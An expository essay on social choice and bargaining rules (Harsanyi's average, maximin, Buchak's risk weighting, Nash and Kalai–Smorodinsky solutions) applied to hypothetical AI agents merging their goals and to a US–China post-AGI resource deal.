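Rawls assumes in his first condition that a chooser with no evidence about the odds can decline to estimate them. Harsanyi thought nobody could avoid estimating them. Suppose you are offered one of two free bets. The first pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election, and the second pays $100 if the candidate loses. It would be foolish to refuse both. If you take the first, you are treating the candidate's chance of winning as at least one-half, and if you take the second, as at most one-half. Harsanyi argued that a chooser who follows maximin is similarly acting as if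 the worst result were almost certain, and that nothing behind the veil justifies such pessimism.

The election bets don't quite prove this. Suppose you have no preference between them but would rather bet $100 on a fair coin than take either. Your indifference suggests that you think the candidate has a one-half chance, but then the coin should be no better, so no single probability explains your choices. Many people choose this way because they dislike unknown odds. Harsanyi would call them irrational for breaking the axioms of expected-utility theory, but he and Rawls disagreed partly about whether those axioms apply when the odds are unknown.

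The argument matters less if we stipulate equal chances to treat the parties equally, as Harsanyi allowed. An observer told that it has a one-half chance of being P knows the odds, so any further caution needs a different justification.

Rawls thought that parties who relied on maximin would find their choice easier to justify to their descendants. Harsanyi thought they would find it harder, because every descendant except the worst-off could complain of losing a life-saving drug or an education for the sake of a trivial benefit to someone else.

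He did accept maximin as a useful approximation, because it requires less information about people's utilities. If a study based on maximin recommended a top income tax rate of 50%, a utilitarian could conclude that the best rate was no higher than that, and probably a little lower. But he thought a basic moral principle had to be exactly right.

### Rules between averaging and maximin

In his final contribution to the debate, Harsanyi argued that people who act together generally trade one group's interests off against another's rather than give either absolute priority. Fleurbaey and colleagues find this preference for a middle ground natural and widely shared.

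Economists often use a family of rules that covers the ground between Harsanyi and Rawls. Each party's utility u is transformed before taking the average, so the observer maximizes the average of:

u^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

The number r measures how strongly the rule favors the party with the lower utility. At r = 0, the formula is u, so the rule maximizes average utility. At r = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm of u replaces it. As r grows, the rule approaches maximin.

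Suppose the observer has an equal chance of being a party with a utility of 0.25 and a party with a utility of 1. At r = 0, this gamble is as good as a guaranteed utility of 0.625. At r = 1, it is as good as a guaranteed 0.5, and at r = 2, a guaranteed 0.4. When r is very large, it is hardly better than a guaranteed 0.25.

In the running example, P's utility is s and Q's is √(1 − s). The best division is the one at which moving a little more to P would raise P's transformed utility by exactly as much as it lowers Q's. This happens when:

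2 × (1 − s)^((1 + r)/2) = s^r

The second column below shows the results. The last column repeats the calculation for P and R, where R's utility on the common scale reaches only 0.01 even when R gets everything.

| r | Units for P in a merger with Q | Units for P in a merger with R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 69.0 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 50 |
| 2 | 64.7 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 63.1 | 2.5 |
| Approaching infinity | 61.8 | 1.0 |

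The choice of r makes little difference to the merger between P and Q. Going all the way from Harsanyi's rule to maximin moves 13.2 units and lowers average utility only from 0.625 to 0.618. In the merger with R, raising r from 0.5 to 2 reduces P's share from 99 units to about 9. An observer's caution therefore matters most when the parties differ greatly in how much utility they get from each unit.

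At r = 1, the parties' units of utility make no difference, which is why P and R split the resources equally. This is also the Nash bargaining solution when both fallbacks are 0. At every other value of r above 0, the parties must agree on a common unit as well as a common zero.

### Do the parties' utilities already contain their caution?

Rawls objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that we use gambles to discover these utilities, but the utilities measure how important things are to people. Suppose a man pays $5 for a ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. The ticket pays back only $1 on average, but buying it makes sense if $1,000 would be at least a thousand times as important to him as $5, perhaps because he urgently needs a large sum.

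Q's utility function reflects its caution in the same way, which is why Harsanyi's observer gives Q its first 25 units. An observer with r above 0 would add more caution to what Q's utilities already contain.

*Total utilitarianism is fine*, a forum post about combining agents' goals, objects to risk-averse choosers. Its example is a person who will be born as either Alice or Bob. If this person wouldn't turn down a gamble as Alice or as Bob, the post argues, they have no reason to turn it down before they are born. Concern for equality should therefore go only as far as the parties' own preference for certainty.

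This seems right if the observer's imaginary gamble is like the gambles that P and Q face. But P's and Q's utilities describe how each feels about risks to its own goals. Neither has any preferences about the risk of being the other party, because neither could face it. Only the observer takes that risk, so the parties' utilities may not determine how cautious the observer should be.

### Real chances and imaginary ones

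In *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010) base their theory on the distinction between the observer's imaginary lottery over who it will be ("accidents of birth") and the real risks that the parties face ("life chances").

Suppose the successor has a machine that P and Q can't share. Whoever gets the machine receives a utility of 1, and the other party receives 0. The successor could give the machine to P or toss a coin for it. If P is given the machine, the observer has a one-half chance of being the party with it. The coin toss also gives the observer a one-half chance of having the machine, whichever party the observer turns out to be. Harsanyi's observer therefore has no preference, though many people would consider the coin toss fairer.

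Harsanyi doubted that such a toss would make anything fairer. Grant and colleagues report that he argued the great lottery of life before birth had already given everyone an equal chance of being each person.

The observer in Grant and colleagues' model follows the Principle of Acceptance, as Harsanyi's does, and is consistent in how it ranks imaginary lotteries over who it will be. But it doesn't have to treat an imaginary chance as equal to a real one. They prove that such an observer calculates each party's expected utility, transforms it, and takes the average. The transformation favors the party with the lower expected utility exactly when the observer prefers real chances to imaginary ones. If the observer is indifferent between the two kinds of chance, the result is Harsanyi's average.

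The r family provides examples of this transformation, such as r = 0.5, which turns a utility of u into 2√u. Giving the machine to P is then worth half of 2 plus half of 0, which is 1. The coin toss gives each party an expected utility of 0.5, which is worth 2√0.5, or about 1.41, so the observer prefers the toss.

This is a reason to set r above 0 even if the observer isn't timid. It is especially strong in a merger, because P and Q never faced the imaginary lottery, and Q can reasonably reply that such a chance was worth nothing to it.

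The theorem doesn't determine which preference the observer should have. Grant and colleagues describe a society whose members intensely dislike real risks, while the observer hardly minds imaginary ones. The observer might then want everyone's fate settled by birth, to spare people the anxiety. In the r family, this preference would mean a value of r below 0.

A preference for real chances also makes it hard to follow a plan. Suppose the coin toss favors P. If the successor applies the same rule again, giving the machine to P is worth 1 and another toss is worth 1.41, so it tosses again. It would do the same after every toss and never hand the machine over, so it has to stick to the result of the first one.

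Using a single value of r for both parties requires another assumption. Suppose the observer thinks that having all 100 units is equally good for P and Q, and that having none is equally bad. Harsanyi's observer must then be indifferent between facing a coin toss for all 100 units as P and facing it as Q. But P would want 50 certain units in exchange for the toss and Q would settle for 25, so an observer might prefer to face it as P, who is more comfortable with risk. Grant and colleagues allow for this by giving each party its own transformation.

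The effect on the division can be large. If the observer leaves P's utility as it is but squares Q's, it values the coin toss at 0.5 for P and only 0.25 for Q. The transformed utilities for any certain division are then s for P and 1 − s for Q, which always total 1, so the observer no longer has a reason to prefer 75 and 25 to another division.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

In expected-utility theory, an agent's attitude to risk comes entirely from its utilities. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) adds a risk function, which determines how much weight an agent gives to benefits it may not receive.

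Her example is a worker who could leave a stable job, with a utility of 4, to join a start-up. The start-up has these possible results:

| Result | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 20% | 1 |
| Moderate success | 50% | 4 |
| Great success | 29% | 6 |
| Amazing success | 1% | 7 |

The expected utility of joining is 4.01, so an expected-utility agent would slightly prefer the start-up. Buchak reaches the same total in steps. The worker is certain to get at least 1, with an 80% chance of another 3, a 30% chance of another 2 and a 1% chance of another 1.

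A cautious worker might square each of these probabilities, so that 80% counts as 64% and 30% as 9%. The start-up is then worth about 3.10, and the worker should stay in the stable job. If the worker gave no weight to any benefit that wasn't certain, the start-up would be worth 1, as it is under maximin. Expected utility and maximin are both special cases of Buchak's theory.

We can apply the same method to the impartial observer. The observer is certain to get at least the lower of the two parties' utilities, and it has a one-half chance of getting the difference between the lower and the higher. Squaring one-half gives one-quarter, so a division is worth:

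¾ × the lower utility + ¼ × the higher utility

In the running example, this rule gives P 61.8 units and Q 38.2, the same division as maximin. A much less cautious rule would do the same, since any weight of about 0.553 or more on the worse-off party produces this division. But in the merger with R, the rule gives P all 100 units, as Harsanyi's rule does, because P gets a hundred times as much utility from each unit as R does and R has only three times the weight. An observer can therefore be quite cautious without letting a party that is almost impossible to satisfy take nearly everything.

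Buchak argues that there is more than one rational way to weigh good scenarios against bad ones. A person who never leaves home for fear of an accident is consistent, though most of us would call that attitude unreasonable. A wide range of reasonable attitudes lies between this extreme and expected utility. She uses her theory to defend relative prioritarianism, the view that everyone's interests count but those of the relatively worse-off count for more.

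Even if caution is permissible, it doesn't follow that the observer should be cautious. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) attributes to Buchak the stronger claim that rational individuals behind the veil ought to be risk averse. P and Q are expected-utility agents, so neither would square the probabilities in its own gambles. If the observer squares probabilities on their behalf, they can ask why it should be more cautious than either of them.

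*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* also argues that this use of the veil can lead to choices that every rational individual involved opposes, and to choices that guarantee a worse distribution. To see how the first can happen, suppose the successor can follow a safe plan that gives P and Q a utility of 0.4 each, or a risky plan with an equal chance of giving both 1 or both 0. P and Q both prefer the risky plan, because its expected utility is 0.5. But an observer who squares the one-half chance of success values the risky plan at only 0.25 and chooses the safe one.

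The rules in the r family have the same problem if they transform the parties' final utilities. At r = 0.5, for example, the risky plan is only as good as a guaranteed utility of 0.25. Grant and colleagues' observer avoids this by transforming expected utilities, so it compares 0.5 with 0.4 and agrees with the parties. But it may later want to abandon its plan, as the repeated coin tosses showed. Harsanyi's average has neither problem, which is probably the best argument for keeping r at 0.

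### Caution and priority for the worse-off

A veil of ignorance can work against whoever is worse off, although people often expect it to help them because the chooser might turn out to be that person. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2008) show this in *The Veil of Ignorance Violates Priority*. They add to Harsanyi's model the information needed to compare people objectively, and find that the veil recommends divisions of wealth that conflict with giving priority to the less able. They get the same result for a different veil, proposed by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

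The following example shows how such a conflict can arise. Two people divide 100 units of wealth. If x is the fraction a person gets, the more able person's well-being is 2√x and the less able person's is √x. The same share therefore does the less able person only half as much good. Here is what each rule gives them:

| Rule | Units for the more able | Units for the less able |
|---|---|---|
| Average well-being (r = 0) | 80 | 20 |
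| r = 0.5 | 61.3 | 38.7 |
| r = 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Maximin | 20 | 80 |

The observer with r = 0.5 is cautious, but still gives more wealth to the person who is already better off. Giving wealth to the less able person is an inefficient way to insure against being that person, because each unit does them so little good. Only an observer with r above 1 gives the less able person more than half of the wealth.

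Moreno-Ternero and Roemer conclude that we should stop using the veil to discover what justice requires. The philosopher Michael Moehler disagrees, arguing that the veil doesn't generally lead to conclusions that deny priority to the worse-off (his article is summarized in Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Impartiality and Prioritarianism*, 2016). The example is consistent with both positions, because the answer changes with r. But it means that someone who uses the veil to defend priority must first justify a large amount of caution, and may end up relying on the concern for the worse-off that the veil was supposed to support.

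Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi originally disagreed about morality, and that neither made a technical mistake about decision theory. Rawls left out probabilities to represent the parties as autonomous people who owe each other justifications. Harsanyi's equal chances represent an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. If so, P and Q can't find the right value of r by studying rational choice alone. They also have to decide which of these ideals their merger should follow.

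### What people choose behind a veil

In 1987 the political scientists Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey put students in a situation resembling the thought experiment. They asked groups of five to agree on a principle for distributing income before chance assigned each student to an income class that affected their pay. The groups could maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, or maximize the average subject to either a guaranteed minimum or a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Most groups chose to maximize the average with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose to maximize the lowest income.

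This result counts against the prediction that people behind a veil will choose maximin, but it doesn't confirm or refute Harsanyi's rule, because the students were choosing between distributions of money, not utility. Suppose a student's utility is the square root of their income. An equal chance of $4 or $64 averages $34, but its expected utility is 5, the same as $25 for certain, so the student would rather have $30 for certain than take the gamble. A guaranteed minimum can therefore appeal to an agent that maximizes expected utility.

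P and Q could adopt the students' principle by guaranteeing each party 20 units and then maximizing average utility. Their division would still be 75 and 25. In a merger between P and R, P would get 80 units and R would get 20, instead of the extreme divisions that averaging and maximin produce. The parties would still have to agree on the size of the minimum, and they can't learn the right size from the experiment.

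In 2019 Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman published seven experiments, with a total of 6,261 participants, on whether the veil changes people's moral judgments. Some participants first considered what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the people affected by a dilemma, then judged the ordinary version of it. They were more likely than participants who skipped the first step to favor the greater good, for example by sacrificing one person to save five or by donating to a more effective charity.

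The choice between saving one life and saving five can't show whether people prefer averaging to maximin. The worst result is death under either option, so the two tie under maximin. Leximin breaks the tie in favor of saving the five, which averaging also favors.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues ran a closer test in 2023, with 2,508 participants in five studies. Participants played a game in which group members harvested trees, and some had much better fields than others. They chose whether an AI assistant would follow a principle of increasing the group's total harvest or one of giving priority to the worst-off players. Participants who chose without knowing their own field favored the worst-off more often than those who knew it. They were also more likely to keep their choice after they learned their position.

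Attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain these choices, and participants behind the veil more often gave fairness as their reason. The veil may therefore have made them think about what the players owed each other rather than fear a bad field. This supports Moehler's view that the dispute is about moral ideals. It doesn't show that P and Q would be irrational to choose the average, because the studies measured which principles people prefer, and people with different values can be equally consistent.

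## Where a weighted sum gives no compromise

Parties who choose to maximize a weighted average of their objectives can end up with no compromise if each values every unit of resources equally, as the paperclip and thumbtack AIs in Alexander's illustration might. Suppose a unit of metal makes one paperclip or one thumbtack, and their successor gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks a weight of 0.4. Each unit adds 0.6 to the weighted sum as a paperclip and only 0.4 as a thumbtack, however many paperclips there already are. The successor therefore makes only paperclips, and the thumbtack AI would rather fight, since it has a 40% chance of winning a war.

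### The flat frontier

P has the same problem when it merges with R, which also gains the same amount from every unit. If we measure both utilities from 0 to 1, a division gives P a utility of s and R a utility of 1 − s. The Pareto frontier is then a straight line, and the successor maximizes:

w × s + (1 − w) × (1 − s)

P gets everything if its weight w is above one-half, and R gets everything if w is below one-half. At exactly one-half, every division gives the same total. In a merger with Q, whose frontier is curved, the same small changes in the weights hardly matter:

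| Weight on P | Units for P in a merger with Q | Units for P in a merger with R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 72.9 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 75 | Any number |
| 0.51 | 76.9 | 100 |

Critch and Russell's result still holds here, since every point on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum. But all the divisions between the two extremes share the same weights, so the weights don't determine which one the successor should choose. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of agents that cooperate without communicating, notes that maximizing a sum can pick out either a single point or a flat stretch of the frontier.

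Suppose P has a 60% chance of winning a war against R, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Fighting is then worth 0.48 to P and 0.32 to R, so both prefer to fighting any division of the 100 units that gives P between 48 and 68. Equal weights are the only ones that allow such a division, but they also allow every other division. If units then became 1% more useful for R's goals, a successor with equal weights would give R all of them.

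Exact ties may be rare. If some metal suited paperclips better and the rest suited thumbtacks better, a successor with equal weights would put each kind to its better use, and both AIs would get something. But the tie would remain for a resource such as energy if it served both goals equally well.

### Drawing the weights at random

Participants in forum discussions of AI mergers have suggested that the parties bargain over a probability distribution, then draw the weights from it. P and R could agree on a 60% chance of putting all the weight on P and a 40% chance of putting it all on R. Before the draw, P and R value this as much as getting 60 and 40 units for certain. The successor is an ordinary expected-utility agent once the weights are drawn.

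A lottery can give two agents a compromise when splitting the resources would not. In an example from these discussions, two AIs each have a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe goes to their favorite item, and 0 otherwise, so an even split would be worthless to both. Suppose the first AI's goal would succeed with probability 0.95 if their successor pursued it, and the second's with probability 0.94. A successor that weights the two utilities equally would always pursue the first goal, because it is slightly more likely to succeed. Choosing the goal by coin toss gives the AIs expected utilities of 0.475 and 0.47.

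The loser of the draw would want its resources back, so both parties have to hand them over beforehand and trust how the draw works. A draw is also wasteful when the frontier is curved. If P and Q tossed a coin for all 100 units, each would have an expected utility of 0.5. An even division gives P the same 0.5 and Q 0.71.

### Dividing the resources

P and R could instead keep their goals separate and divide the resources, 60 units for P and 40 for R. Then neither has to lose a random draw, and they don't have to compare their utilities. They could still build a joint successor that keeps a separate budget for each goal.

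A successor with fixed budgets can miss opportunities, though. Suppose it will discover a technology that doubles the value of every unit for one of the two goals, with an equal chance of either. If each goal has a budget of 50 units, each party gets a utility of 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, for an average of 0.75. A successor with equal weights would give all 100 units to the goal that benefited, so each party would get 2 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 1.

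Any weight on P between one-third and two-thirds leads to the same plan in this case, so the exact weights hardly matter. A weighted sum can therefore produce a stable compromise while the parties don't know which goal will be easier to serve. Once they find out, one party gets nothing and has as much reason to break the agreement as the loser of a coin toss.

### Multiplying instead of adding

A successor could also multiply the parties' utilities, using the weights as exponents:

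(P's utility)^a × (R's utility)^(1 − a)

A small transfer to P raises the first factor in proportion to a/s and lowers the second in proportion to (1 − a)/(1 − s). The product is highest when these two ratios are equal, at s = a. With exponents of 0.6 and 0.4, P gets 60 units and R gets 40, so this rule does produce the 60/40 mix in Alexander's illustration. Changing a by 0.01 moves only one unit.

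*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) calls the outcome that maximizes such a product the weighted Nash solution. With equal exponents, it becomes the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. If the parties' utilities without an agreement (the disagreement point) aren't 0, the rule multiplies their gains over that point.

For P and Q, whose fallbacks are 0, the Nash solution maximizes s × √(1 − s). P gets 66.7 units and Q gets 33.3, with utilities of 0.667 and 0.577. At this division, moving one more unit from Q to P would raise P's utility by 1.5% and lower Q's by 1.5%. Rachmilevitch's *The Nash bargaining solution* (2023) gives the general condition that both parties must have the same ratio of marginal utility to utility.

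Rescaling either party's utility doesn't change which division has the highest product. If we double Q's numbers, the product doubles for every division, so the highest is still at 66.7 and 33.3. The same change greatly altered the division under both an equal-weight sum and maximin. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) explains the Nash solution's invariance by picturing the two utilities as the sides of a rectangle, with the solution at the largest area. Stretching an axis multiplies every area by the same number, so the same rectangle remains the largest.

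The zero point does matter. If the alternative to merging is a war that P has a 60% chance of winning and that destroys nothing, the rule maximizes (s − 0.6) × (√(1 − s) − 0.4). P then gets 72.7 units and Q gets 27.3, so P benefits from its strength. But neither party can end up worse off than without a deal, which normalized sums don't guarantee. In an example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, both parties have a utility of 0 without a compromise, but maximizing a variance-normalized sum gives one party −1 and the other 3.

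The same paper notes that the Nash solution also comes out of a model of ordinary bargaining. The parties take turns making offers, and after each rejection there is a small chance that the talks break down. As that chance approaches zero, the agreement approaches the Nash solution.

The Nash solution's closest rival is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. P and Q would get 61.8 and 38.2 units. The two rules also treat parties that share a goal differently. In an example with three players, two of whom have the same goal, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the pair half of the surplus and the Nash solution gives them two-thirds. The paper presents this as an advantage of the Nash solution, since two parties should have more say than one. But it also means that P could gain by copying itself before the merger. If both copies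 counted, P's utility would appear twice in the Nash product, and P's goals would get 80 units.

### A scale on which the average and maximin agree

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant used the Nash solution to connect Harsanyi's rule with maximin. Suppose the parties know the observer's chance of being each of them and the zero point of each utility function, but not the units. Suppose also that they can randomize and that some plan gives everyone positive utility. Garrabrant showed that we can then choose the units so that maximizing the observer's average utility and maximizing the lowest utility both give the Nash solution.

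In the running example, this means multiplying P's utility by 1.5 and Q's by 1.73, so that each has a utility of 1 at the Nash solution:

| Units for P | P's rescaled utility | Q's rescaled utility | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 0.987 | 0.75 |
| 66.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75 | 1.13 | 0.87 | 0.996 | 0.87 |
| 90 | 1.35 | 0.55 | 0.949 | 0.55 |

The proof starts from the outcome with the highest product of utilities, which also has the highest average logarithm of utility. Rescaling a party's utility only adds a constant to its logarithm, so we can set everyone's utility to 1 at this outcome without changing which outcome is best. Suppose another plan had an average utility above 1. The successor could follow that plan with a tiny probability and keep to the original outcome otherwise. Near 1, the logarithm of a number rises at the same rate as the number,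 so this mixture would raise the average logarithm too. But the average logarithm was already as high as possible, so no such plan exists. The lowest utility can't rise above 1 either, because then the average would too.

With unequal chances, the probabilities become the exponents in the product. If the observer has a 60% chance of being P, P gets 75 units, compared with 88.9 when the same probabilities are weights in a sum. With three or more parties, other outcomes can also satisfy both rules on some scale, unless we require everyone to have the same utility.

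Economists knew the central idea much earlier. Rachmilevitch credits Lloyd Shapley with showing in 1969 that, among solutions unaffected by rescaling, only the Nash solution meets both the utilitarian and egalitarian goals on some scale. The connection also falls within the subject of *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash* (Yaari, 1981), which re-examines theories of distributive justice. Rachmilevitch adds that with two parties the Nash solution always lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian outcomes, as 66.7 lies between 75 and 61.8, but with three parties it may not.

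*Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining* describes a related procedure. The parties first use their bargaining power to settle a set of acceptable weights. An arbitrator then chooses both the weights and the outcome for each bargain by a maximin criterion. The result is the weighted Nash solution.

Nash's own argument works on the same scale. He required an efficient outcome that treats identical parties identically and doesn't depend on the units of utility. He also required that removing options the parties wouldn't have chosen leaves their choice unchanged. On this scale, no division of the 100 units gives P and Q a total utility above 2. In a larger problem where they could have any pair of positive utilities totaling up to 2, the two parties would be identical, so each would have to get 1. Removing the options that P and Q don't really have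 leaves this choice unchanged.

Garrabrant's result doesn't settle the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls, because it relies on a scale chosen to make their rules agree. If P and R had already accepted the common scale on which R gains only a hundredth as much as P from each unit, the two rules would still give opposite answers, while the Nash solution would give each party 50 units. The Nash solution is attractive for parties with no common scale, but a party who believes in such a scale has no reason to give it up.

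### Preferring a coin toss to both of its results

Suppose P and R must decide who gets a machine they can't share. If either gets it for certain, the other has a utility of 0, so the product of their utilities is 0. A coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. A successor that maximizes the product therefore prefers the toss to either outcome.

No expected-utility agent can have this preference, because the expected utility of a toss is never higher than that of its better result. The preference breaks the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same probabilities.

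Garrabrant rejects the axiom and illustrates why with a married couple. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob wants to live in Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much more. Suppose that their utilities are:

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Boston | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| California | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If California were impossible, the couple would choose Boston. While the job is still possible, they compare complete plans. Choosing Atlanta as the backup gives expected utilities of 1.1 for Alice and 8.2 for Bob, with a product of 9.02. Boston gives 1 and 8.6, with a product of 8.6. They choose Atlanta because its product is higher, which happens because Bob already expects to do so well.

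If the offer falls through, a couple that redid the calculation would switch to Boston, and might even pay to abandon the plan they had preferred. Garrabrant answers that they should keep to the plan, since Atlanta was Alice's part of a fair agreement. This is consistent, but it requires the couple to remember possibilities that no longer exist. A successor that maximized a product would have to do the same, perhaps for a very long time.

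Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He finds that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which he shows require that randomizing never leave the group strictly better off or strictly worse off. Together with other standard conditions, these two requirements lead to relative utilitarianism, the sum of utilities after range normalization. P and R then get equal weights, so they tie again.

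### Diamond's fair lottery

The economist Peter Diamond raised the best-known objection of this kind against Harsanyi in 1967. If two people would benefit equally from something, equal weights make a society indifferent between giving it to one of them and tossing a coin for it. Diamond preferred the toss because it gives both a fair chance. He accepted the independence axiom for individual choices, where only the final result matters, but thought a society should also care about how it decides.

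Harsanyi replied in a 1975 article on whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". He argued that people who act for others should be held to higher standards of rationality than people who act for themselves, so an axiom that binds individuals should bind society too. His defenders can still allow lotteries for practical reasons. For example, if P's engineers designed the successor, R might trust a coin toss more than the successor's judgment.

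Another way to save the axiom is to describe the results more fully. Losing after a fair toss then counts as a different result from losing without one, so a society can prefer the first without violating the axiom. But P and R care only about resources, not about how they lost, so a successor built only from their preferences has no reason to care about that either.

### Do the parties want a safe split?

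Defenders of the weighted sum also question whether linear agents are denied anything they want. P and R are each indifferent between 50 units for certain and a coin toss for all 100. *Total utilitarianism is fine* argues that people find the sum's behavior strange because they imagine Alice and Bob with diminishing returns, like real people. If Alice and Bob preferred a safe share, their utility functions would be concave, the frontier would be curved, and a weighted sum would give a compromise. Agents whose utility was the square of their share would prefer the toss, since it would be worth 0.5 to each of them and 50 units for certain would be worth 0.25.

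This is a good answer to the view that P and R need an even division instead of a coin toss, but it doesn't justify giving everything to P without a toss. R values that outcome at 0 and the toss at 0.5, so R has a real complaint whatever its attitude to risk.

The parties can answer this complaint without building a successor that breaks the independence axiom. They can use the product once to choose a point on the frontier, then give the successor a weighted sum that is highest at that point. For P and Q, the Nash division of 66.7 and 33.3 corresponds to weights of 0.464 and 0.536 on the original scales. If the total later rose unexpectedly to 400 units, a successor that still maximized the product would give P 266.7 and Q 133.3, while one with these fixed weights would again give all the extra units to P. P and Q would therefore want to apply the product to complete plans that covered every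 total they thought possible.

Maximizing the product gives P and R 50 units each, but the only weighted sum that allows this division also allows all the others. They would need to add a clause to their agreement that specifies either the division itself or a coin toss that both can check.

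## Agreements made while the parties really do not know who will be stronger

Rival powers are often uncertain enough without a coin toss, because neither knows who would win a war or a race to build the strongest AI. They may then find a deal that both prefer to taking the risk, without either having to imagine being anyone else.

### Not knowing who will win

Harsanyi's observer imagines an equal chance of being P with P's goals or Q with Q's goals. In a real contest, each agent knows whether it is P or Q and judges a deal only by its own goals, so nobody has to compare P's utility with Q's.

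The odds of winning replace the observer's equal chances, and they can be very unequal. Suppose the alternative to merging is a war whose winner takes all 100 units undamaged. At even odds, P values the war as much as a certain 50 units and Q values it as much as a certain 25, so both prefer any merger that gives P between 50 and 75 units. If P has an 80% chance of winning, that range becomes 80 to 96. The observer's division of 75 and 25 is at the edge of the range for even odds, where Q gains nothing by agreeing. Parties who really do not know who will win may therefore agree to different terms from those the observer would choose, even when they are equally strong.

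### Ten thousand units or one

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through a possible deal between the United States and China. Each country starts with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost everything, and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1.

Both countries have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. In base 10, 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and one unit has a utility of 0. At even odds, the expected utility of the race is 2, the same as receiving 100 units for certain. An even split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

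Both countries accept an even split whenever the US has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. The US prefers 5,000 certain units to the race as long as four times its chance of winning is less than 3.70, the logarithm of 5,000, which means a chance below about 92%. The same limit applies to China, whose chance is below 92% when the US's is above 8%.

Forethought leaves the exact division to negotiation. The last column below applies the Nash bargaining solution, with the race as the fallback:

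| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Units left to bargain over | Units for the US under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,020 | 8,850 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,690 | 9,380 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 | 9,850 |

Some deal is possible at any of these odds, but the weaker side's share shrinks almost in step with its chance of winning.

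### Parties that don't mind the risk

The example depends on how cautious the countries are. With logarithmic utility, going from 5,000 units to 10,000 is worth the same as going from 1 to 2. A government might value national wealth this way, but an AI that maximizes the number of paperclips would not value paperclips this way.

If both parties value every unit equally, neither gains from insurance against losing, and the race at even odds is worth the average of 10,000 and 1, or 5,000.5 units, to each. Each would therefore refuse an even split of 5,000. No other division would satisfy both, because together they would need 10,001 units and the deal has only 10,000 to divide.

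They may still want to avoid the cost of a conflict. If a conflict destroyed a tenth of the winner's resources, fighting would be worth only 4,500.5 units to each side, and both would gain from an even split. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is in no actor's interest, including the likely winner's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes everything, so players deploy a dangerous AI early even though they expect a net loss from doing so. Sharing enough of the prize removes this incentive.

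A much stronger party that values every unit equally would accept an equal split only if conflict would destroy much of the prize. With a 90% chance of winning, it would accept half only if the conflict destroyed more than 44% of the prize. With logarithmic utility, it would accept half even if the conflict destroyed nothing.

The more cautious party is also in a weaker bargaining position. Suppose the odds are even, China has logarithmic utility and the US values every unit equally. The Nash solution then gives the US about 8,620 units and China 1,380. China gains safety but gives up most of the 5,000 units it would have received from an even split.

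Forethought compares early deals to choices behind a veil of ignorance, but acknowledges that the real veil is only partial. In this example, it doesn't hide the parties' attitudes to risk. Rawls's parties don't know theirs, so none of them can profit from being more willing to take risks than the others.

### Why the stronger party may withdraw

Forethought also shows that the expected gains from a deal shrink as the parties learn more. If the odds are even today but the parties will soon learn that one side has a 90% chance, waiting until then reduces the units left to bargain over from 9,800 to about 6,020.

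The leading side may still be tempted to wait. Suppose the US has an 80% chance today, and news will soon move this to 95% or 65% with equal probability. If the two countries always split the surplus evenly, the US would get about 5,790 units from a deal today, but waiting is worth as much to it as 6,500 certain units. China would get 4,210 units today, and waiting is worth only 2,980 to it. China can therefore offer the US 6,700 units now and keep 3,300, which leaves both better off than if they waited.

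A deal to share resources has to bind the winner of the race before anyone knows who that will be, because afterward the winner has nothing to gain by sharing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a country may value a guaranteed 20% of future resources more than a 20% chance of controlling all of them, but the guarantee is worth little if a country that wins can keep everything.

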